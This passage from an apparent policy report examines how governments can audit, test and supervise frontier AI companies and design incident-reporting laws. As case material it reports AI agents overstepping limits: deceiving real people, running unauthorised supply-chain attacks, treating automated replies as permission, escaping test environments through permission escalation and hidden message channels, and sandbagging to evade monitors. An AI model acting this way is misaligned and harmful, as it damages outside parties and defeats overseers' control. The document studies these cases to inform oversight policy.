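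Safety documents show what a company knew and how it justified its decisions. The most useful document is often the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. Interviews with staff can show whether the company did what the documents describe. For example, an examiner who talked to OpenAI's staff in June might have heard about the warning signs from May. But employees may hold back if they think their employer will learn what they said.

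### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an examiner's conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | What the examiner sees | What the examiner can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; other models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
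| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing power and past incidents; staff in several departments | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; all relevant staff, decisions and safety communications; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
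| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, sites and staff as well, at short notice and through several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 its authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

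An AAL-1 review of an OpenAI product in June would almost certainly have missed what was about to happen, because the problem was in internal tests of other models. AAL-2 reviewers would have seen records of earlier incidents and talked to several teams, so they would have had a fair chance of finding the May warning if their sample included those tests. At AAL-3, reviewers can by default examine everything the company does.

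The scale comes from auditing practice in other industries, so how much each level would catch at an AI company is still a matter of judgement. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for this work.

### Voluntary testing before release

Governments have most experience with voluntary testing. A developer tells the technical body that a model is coming and gives it access to a late version, sometimes one without safeguards. The body's staff run tests, study the records and discuss the findings with the developer, which then decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned. As UK AISI argued in 2024, a state tester can use secret intelligence to judge risks to national security, which private evaluators usually can't do.

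Developers keep control over outside access to their models, which is the weakness of this approach. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of results. Still, two UK AISI exercises in 2026 produced information that company reports could not have replaced.

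In late July the institute ran seven models on a new simulated network and an older one to compare them. It did 122 runs in all, on its own research systems. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block attacks, and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

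Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

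These figures cannot be read as failure rates. The runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

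UK AISI learned that a model might deceive real people, without being told to, in order to finish a task. The institute had never seen this so clearly. The evidence was in its own logs, so it did not have to wait for a company to disclose it. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when a general alert flagged unusual data leaving the network. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour.

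UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. This time the whole test was simulated, and the agents could not reach any live systems. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the testers rewrote the instructions to limit it to listed local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

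The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, was more reassuring. It said Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. UK AISI, however, found Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an unauthorised attack.

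Both findings can be right, because the tasks differed and UK AISI had turned off some filters. In an update six days after release, OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. But a government that relied on the overview would have expected Astra to respect limits better than Sol, and Astra did much worse in at least one dangerous setting.

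### Tests that models recognise and tests that come too late

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. UK AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra results. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, the isolated environments it uses for testing, had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it.

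The true rate for Astra could be higher or lower than 29.2 per cent, because a model might behave well if it suspects that someone is watching, or attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real. The July runs help because the targets were real, although UK AISI is not sure when the agents understood that.

Examiners can reduce the problem by comparing test results with logs from ordinary use, or by studying a model's internals for signs that it is hiding an ability. They can also build tests around past incidents, an approach that UK AISI thinks it can expand substantially. These tests will miss new kinds of failure, and the institute calls how to find those an urgent and open question.

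A more practical objection is the lack of time before release. UK AISI published its Astra findings 25 days after the model came out. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two weeks after that model's release, but OpenAI says the institute had tested a pre-release version. Publication dates also don't show when officials first knew of the findings. For example, the institute shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before publishing them.

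Running a test often takes less time than preparing it and studying the records afterwards. The Zero Energy network took five months to build, while the median run on it took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A technical body can save time by having tests ready before a model arrives and by starting on earlier versions, provided it rechecks important results on the final one. Cutting runs short is a poor way to save time, because UK AISI has found that models can do more when testers allow them more computing power. A guaranteed minimum testing period would also help, but a company has to agree to it or a law has to require it.

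### Keeping access secure

Companies have good reason to worry about deep access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or the model weights. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Testers also have reason to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the tests can train its models to pass them.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several remedies from other industries. Examiners can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and different examiners can see different parts of the material. In company mergers, "clean teams" read confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it would create a conflict of interest. For testing, the paper recommends secure environments that prevent leaks and keep the developer from watching. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a version of this using protected areas of computer chips, though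 only with small systems not in commercial use. Contracts can make examiners liable for leaks. These measures answer much of the security objection to AAL-2, which samples a company's records and doesn't require examiners to take the weights away.

Testers also have to protect outsiders from the models they test. After the July incident, UK AISI decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it began adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. It also added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. The institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but a router error placed the models further inside the simulated network than intended. Even experienced testers make setup mistakes, so the outer barriers need to work even when something inside them is wrong.

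### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model just before release shows little about how the company used it in the months before. Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside a company for a long period and follow its models through training and internal use. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

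To put such a pledge into practice, a company would sign an agreement with an outside organisation, which should choose the evaluators. The evaluators would have accounts on the company's systems and the right to read logs and question employees. They would follow training runs and internal launches as they happened, raise concerns with management and report to somebody outside the company. If they could report only to management, the company would get expert advice but the government would learn nothing new.

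The closest thing to a trial so far is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, but it lasted only six days and came after the event. Evaluators who stay for months face pressures that a short visit avoids. They may come to see the company's staff as colleagues, and the company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

A good agreement would run for a fixed term and let evaluators warn the technical body of a serious danger without asking permission. It would also require the company to explain publicly any decision to end it early. To judge how far Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their pledges, an outsider would need to know who the evaluators are, which systems they can access and whom they report to. The most convincing evidence that a company had carried out its pledge would be a published finding it had wanted to keep quiet.

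### Independent audit

An auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The company and the auditor first agree on the scope and the level of assurance. The auditor then examines systems and documents, interviews staff, repeats some of the company's own tests and gives the company a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, and in some cases the regulator, should get the full report, and that the public should get a summary. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it.

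An audit goes out of date quickly because a company can add a tool or loosen a filter the day after the auditor leaves, which may change the model's behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so an annual audit could miss an entire version. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, examining new releases and incidents when they occur, and monitoring the rest automatically. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

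The usual objection is that the company pays the auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can shop around for a less demanding one. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3 and above, the audit would have to be funded by someone other than the company.

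These rules would help, but who hires and dismisses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Companies could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and a public body could assign each company an auditor paid from that fund. Companies would still bear the cost but could no longer reward an auditor for a favourable report.

Illinois will make audits a legal duty from 2028 under SB 315. The delay gives auditors time to recruit and agree on methods, which matters because the field is small, but developers will release several more generations of models before the duty begins. If the forecasts in *Frontier AI Auditing* are roughly right, auditors should by then be able to do much more than test a single product for a few weeks, and regulators would have little reason to accept such limited testing.

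Two California bills address who should do this work. AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns independent bodies that verify the safety of AI systems. A registry shows the public who the auditors are and gives people a place to send complaints. It does not make auditors competent or independent unless the state sets conditions for joining and removes those who break them. A weak registry could do harm, because companies might present registration as a state endorsement.

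### Continuous supervision, as for large banks

Large banks can get into trouble between audits, so their regulators watch them all the time. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors receive regular reports from a bank, some daily, and often meet its managers. If something looks wrong, they can demand more records and investigate in depth. They mostly check whether the bank manages its own risks properly and don't try to measure every risk themselves.

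An AI company's regular reports could cover large training runs, new internal uses of models, security incidents and alerts from monitoring systems. Supervisors would discuss these reports with the company's safety staff and sometimes repeat a test whose result surprised them. They could work from their own offices, as British bank regulators tend to do, except when they needed to examine a model's internals.

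This arrangement suits frontier AI because there are few companies to watch. Assigning a team the size of the Federal Reserve's to each of five developers would take 75 to 100 supervisors. At an assumed $400,000 each, that is $30 million to $40 million a year, three to four times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. A fee on the companies could cover the cost, as is common in banking.

A supervisor who saw OpenAI's incident records in early July could have asked why the evaluations were resuming. It is less certain that the question would have changed anything, since OpenAI's own leaders had misread the signs. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the established risk measures that bank supervisors can use.

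Supervisors depend heavily on the companies they watch. They see mostly what the company collects for them, and managers can still talk privately. Supervisors may also absorb the company's outlook or hope for a job there, which is a greater danger than in ordinary regulation because they have so much discretion. Moving staff between companies every few years reduces this risk, but it loses knowledge that took time to build. It may be better to keep the team in place and have a separate group review its judgements. Supervision also needs a legal basis, because a company that takes part voluntarily can withdraw when the questions become uncomfortable.

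## Deciding which incidents companies must report, and how fast

Outside examiners can find only the problems that show up in the models and records they get to see. Governments need companies to report the rest, so a law has to define which incidents companies must report and how soon. California already has such a law, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

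### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold somebody responsible;
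- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety (harm that a system does to people), security (harm that outsiders do to the system) or violations of rights;
- how far a danger must have developed, from a mere hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who can learn the reporter's identity;
- what the receiver does with a report.

Aviation's best-known system and California's SB 53 differ on nearly all of these.

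| Choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Monitoring and response by the state |
| Reporter and receiver | People who work in aviation, to NASA | Frontier developers and the public, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of event | Safety | Safety and some security |
| Stage of danger | Hazards and near misses | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm |
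| Compulsion | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it | The state knows which company reported |
| Follow-up | Warnings to the industry about hazards | State review, and an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. A pilot is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may punish her for it, so an agency that wants to punish companies can't rely on voluntary reports. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, and they suggest that a government that wants to do both may need separate systems.

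Who should report depends on who holds the information. Pesticides harm farm workers and consumers far from the factory, so American authorities collect reports from doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and most state governments. In July, Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI had worked out what had happened, so a scheme that took reports only from developers would have received nothing until OpenAI worked it out.

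Volunteers already run public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim consider these a good start but find that they often lack the detail needed to prevent similar incidents, partly because companies and governments contribute little. Eight of the nine industries also have some official or industry system.

### Why NASA runs aviation's near-miss system

American airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Since 1975, people in the industry have also been able to report lesser events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA handed the running of ASRS entirely to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear it. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

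Another reason to keep such a system away from the regulator is that reports of near misses can make it look as if the regulator has been doing a poor job, so it may not try very hard to collect them. An agency that isn't responsible for the industry's safety record has less reason to avoid them.

ASRS has received more than two million reports and has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed. Wei and Heim attribute this to the guarantees ASRS gives people who file reports and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in designing the system.

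Railways copied the model with much less success. Their Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends reports to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted organization receive the reports is therefore not enough to make companies take part.

AI may resemble rail more than aviation in this respect. Frontier developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Removing names would also protect reporters less, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an escape could reveal the company, and perhaps the team, it came from. An AI version of ASRS would cost little to try, but a government should not count on it as its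 main source of reports.

Congress is considering a body that would be similarly separate from enforcement. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would investigate major incidents and recommend ways to prevent a repeat, but it could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not make anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would need to learn of an incident before it could vote to investigate, so it would complement a reporting duty but could not replace one.

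### Near misses and compulsory reports

Near misses matter because they are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another medical estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is similar, a law that requires companies to report only injuries will leave out most of the evidence about how injuries happen.

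Researchers broadly agree that authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, but a government could make reporting compulsory and still promise not to punish those who report. That combination would suit AI better than voluntary reporting. Under it, a company would face a penalty for hiding a containment failure but not for reporting one.

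Companies file many reports when the law requires them to. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database, come from manufacturers that are legally required to submit them. Reporting requirements may also change companies' behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim discuss, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 per cent on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. This may be because the requirement deterred careless practices.

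Companies also exploit badly drafted duties. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. When rules on disclosing car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that the faults were safety-related, and one later recalled its cars for the same faults investigators had identified. Drafters of an AI law should expect companies to exploit any exception for tests in a similar way.

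### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, gives four kinds of critical safety incident. They apply to the Hugging Face intrusion as follows:

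- *Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.* No public account of the intrusion mentions an injury, so this clause does not apply, whatever happened to any weights.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.* The agents' conduct fits part of the definition, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage to property, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.
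- *Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.* OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no known injury.
- *Deception of the developer by a model to subvert controls or monitoring.* This clause requires no injury. However, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause is open to dispute. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. The intrusion also arguably showed an increased risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, since the agents broke into a real company without human help.

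Deception is harder to show. KQED reports that, by OpenAI's account, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, gave themselves wider permissions and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. That is closer to bypassing security controls than to deceiving anyone. The agents' unsanctioned message channel is better evidence, but they did not necessarily use it to mislead OpenAI. A state lawyer could make a case under this clause, but it would be difficult.

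SB 53 probably did not cover the intrusion, because it may not have involved the deception that one clause requires and it did too little harm for the other clauses. KQED reached the same conclusion in July, for two reasons that overstate the law's limits. It said the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, but the deception clause does not depend on injury. It also said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only to tests designed to produce the deception.

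Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong. He said he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, and this one passed only after changes that eased industry opposition. Wiener also said that more work remains because AI keeps changing. His defence reasonably explains what could pass in 2025, but it does not show that the law's reporting triggers are in the right place.

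The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so an escaped agent that might soon hurt somebody would not trigger it unless one of the four clauses applied.

SB 53 covers models that a company never releases, because it defines frontier models by computing power, not by whether they are sold. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California could have learned from these summaries that OpenAI was worried about its internal agents, but they cover the company's assessments, not individual events.

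Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers the public a confidential portal. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, while it can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider may also struggle to explain why an event meets a legal definition that depends on what happened inside another company.

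### New York, the EU and the Pentagon

New York's RAISE Act would have given the same result, because its four clauses match California's, but it was not yet in force. The amending bill, S. 8828, was signed on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate also excludes a fall in a company's share value from property damage, so a stock market loss after an AI attack could not help an incident reach the $1 billion threshold.

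The main change in New York's law is the deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it did. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an advance on California's 15 days. The reasonable-belief test may matter more, because it prevents a company from delaying the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred.

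Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Wei and Heim find this definition somewhat ambiguous.

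The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the act, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

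The intrusion fits the Code's cybersecurity category better than anything in SB 53, because the Code mentions cyberattacks and does not require them to cause injury. A cautious company would have reported it, but OpenAI could have disputed that it had to. The act's own definition depends on harm, so the duty to report would depend largely on what the agents damaged or whose data they reached. The act also regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the attack was not one of them, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

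US Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. The bill would cover companies that have or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon of anything that presents an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of Congress.

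S. 5601 would also require contractors to report espionage, theft, sabotage and similar threats to their models, and to renew this information at least every 90 days. These provisions protect models from people, but models carried out the July intrusion. The 72-hour duty would cover that intrusion if an AI system that breaks into companies counts as an acute national security risk, though a contractor's lawyers could argue that an attack on one private company does not qualify.

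The next table compares the deadlines, using 20 July as the date of discovery because that is when OpenAI says it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a first report | Last day to report the intrusion, if covered | Was it covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 4 August | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July | No |
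| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; Code voluntary | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Arguably |
| S. 5601 | Bill in committee | 72 hours | 23 July | No, but the bill's wording might cover a similar case |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a shorter deadline would have gained nothing in this case unless it had started running earlier. A duty to send a full account later would have helped governments more, since OpenAI did not publish its technical report until 26 August. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a company to amend its first report but do not require it to. The Code requires regular updates and a final report.

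Wei and Heim favour reporting severe incidents in stages, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later. Reporting this way lets an authority decide quickly whether to respond, and the company doesn't have to guess at causes it has not yet investigated.

### When the clock starts

A lot of time can pass before any reporting deadline begins. On 18 June 2026, for example, an AI system gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

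If the access was discovered on 1 August, it had gone unnoticed for 44 days, and notification took another 40. If it was discovered on 31 August, it had gone unnoticed for 74 days, and notification took another 10. Even with the 1 August date, which best supports the case for a strict deadline, more than half the delay came before discovery.

Notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if discovery came on 26 August or later. A 72-hour limit would have required notice by 3 September at the latest. Either limit might have brought notice some weeks earlier, but neither would have shortened the first 44 days. SB 53 itself would have helped little, because most of its reporting triggers do not cover access to a portal without injury or catastrophic harm, and it does not require a developer to notify the victim.

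Faster discovery depends on monitoring. A law could require developers to monitor their tests and keep the logs. It could also start the reporting period when an employee or an automated alert first identifies the relevant facts, so that a company could not claim it discovered the problem only when its leadership understood it. This rule would produce some false alarms, because an alert that looks serious at first may turn out a few days later to be a faulty test.

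The choice matters even in the well-documented July case. Reuters' sources said OpenAI recognised its agent on 16 July, while OpenAI dates its discovery to 20 July. If the sources are right, a 72-hour reporting period that began with reasonable belief would have ended on 19 July, before OpenAI says it had discovered the incident. An authority would need records of who knew what and when to settle such a dispute.

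SB 53 requires California's reporting mechanism to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. It does not require the date of discovery, so the state cannot work out from these items whether a report was on time. Adding the dates of the first alert and of discovery would take a company almost no extra work.

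### Narrow and wide triggers

A narrow trigger limits reports to a small number of serious incidents and makes companies' duties clear, but it also excludes warning signs. SB 53's injury clauses did not apply to the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May, because nobody had been hurt. If a law had covered such access, the state could have received a report weeks before the attack.

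A wide trigger would catch such signs but could overwhelm the receiver with trivial reports. Wei and Heim warn that a system can fill up with product complaints, and that duplicate paperwork discourages people from reporting. Companies might also send everything they have to avoid later accusations of hiding something, leaving officials to find the important cases.

Frontier AI companies may have few enough incidents for a small expert team to read every report. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, though the period they cover is unclear. If five companies each had 80 such incidents a year, the team would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. That is far fewer than aviation's two million reports, although properly investigating even a tenth of the 400 would be much more work than reading them.

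How the law counts incidents could make a bigger difference. The July attack involved thousands of actions by hundreds of agents, but it was one incident. A law that required a report for every unauthorised action would be useless. It would be better to require one report for each connected series of events, stating how many agents and actions were involved. Companies could then combine separate failures into one report, so the law should also require separate reports for events with different causes.

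A workable rule could require companies to report any case in which a model reaches an outside system without the developer's permission, or takes an unauthorised action against outside people or systems. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets this test, and so does the internet access in May. The test must cover actions as well as access because an agent may have permission to use the internet and then misuse it, as happened in UK AISI's own tests in July. Cases that meet the test deserve a short report within days, whether or not anyone was harmed.

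Companies could report failures that stay inside their own networks in a quarterly log. Officials would learn of these failures later, but they could still see whether one company's failures were becoming more frequent. A company need not report an automatic alert that turns out to have an innocent explanation, provided it keeps the record for an auditor.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an internal failure can be the last warning before an external one. A quarterly log of the disruption to OpenAI's research infrastructure in early July would have reached officials too late to stop the attack. A stricter rule would require companies to report promptly whenever an agent disables a system or gets around a security control, though this would produce more false alarms. The stricter rule is probably worth trying first, because few companies are involved and an authority can drop any category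 of report that proves useless.

### Attempts to widen the duty

In August 2026 OpenAI asked for a broader reporting duty under SB 53, which weakens the claim that the industry could not tolerate one. The request also suited OpenAI, which had already disclosed its worst known incident and would benefit if rivals had to disclose theirs.

Widening California's definition of a reportable incident will probably take another act of the legislature. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident". New York has more flexibility because the office that will enforce the RAISE Act may consider extra reporting requirements through its own rules.

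Penalties in both states are low for developers with revenue above $500 million. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York had originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. With penalties this low, the duty to report relies heavily on companies' fear of bad publicity.

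The main bill in Congress on incident reporting is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, called an AI system's breakout from its developer's testing environment, reported that week, "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

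The original bill may not have covered the incident she had in mind. PolicyRisk's summary lists stolen model weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk among the bill's critical safety incidents. The July attack would qualify if loss of control counts without an injury, but not if the bill includes California's injury condition.

This wording would have mattered even more because, according to BillTrack50's summary, the original bill would have overridden state laws that impose new incident-reporting duties on developers. With a narrow federal trigger in place, California could not have widened its own.

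By late November, Trahan was reworking the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan may be able to advance the bill in the House without a Republican partner, though the president could still veto it.

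The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has a wide trigger. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. They would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities before anyone had used them, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The July attack would very likely have met this trigger, with a report due by 27 July. However, the duty would apply only to models that Commerce had designated, and officials might not know about an unreleased research model in time to designate it.

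A proposed Defense Department programme would go further still, covering any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails or performs materially worse, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. A military department can use such a broad definition for systems it operates or buys, because it can tell its own staff which reports it needs. If a company with hundreds of millions of users had to apply the same definition to every chatbot error, it would produce the flood of reports that Wei and Heim warn about.

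If several of these proposals pass, one attack could require separate reports to California, New York, the AI Office, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, with deadlines ranging from three to fifteen days. American cybersecurity law already has this problem, with at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. SB 53 partly addresses it by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, even if the report goes only to federal officials. New York allows the same substitution but requires that the state receive a copy at the same time.

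## Building secure channels between companies and governments

A timely report must still reach people who can use it, without leaking. Information about AI risks can take four routes: from companies to governments, from company to company, between governments, and from governments to the public. Each route should carry different information and needs different safeguards.

### Matching information to recipients

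*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides what a developer knows into three categories. Information about development and deployment, such as the data, methods and computing power behind a planned training run, would go only to governments. Information about risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. The same recipients would learn about mitigations, meaning a company's safeguards and internal controls, including cases where these failed.

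This division lets a company warn its rivals without telling them how it builds its models. For example, it would tell only governments where its training data centres are, but tell all the recipients if its model had broken into somebody's network. Some information is harder to classify. A technique for making a model behave as intended reduces risk, but it may also be part of what makes the model good, and the paper does not settle such cases.

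The paper gives four reasons companies hold information back. They could lose trade secrets, damage their reputation, expose themselves to lawsuits, or take these risks while their competitors stay silent. A legal duty to disclose test results may also discourage rigorous testing.

Legislators have mostly enacted the part of this scheme that concerns reports to governments. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both have rules for reporting incidents, and SB 53 also requires summaries of risk from internal use. The law still doesn't cover most near misses, and California's reports go to the state, not to other developers or independent experts.

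| Route | What to send | Recipient | Main safeguards | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
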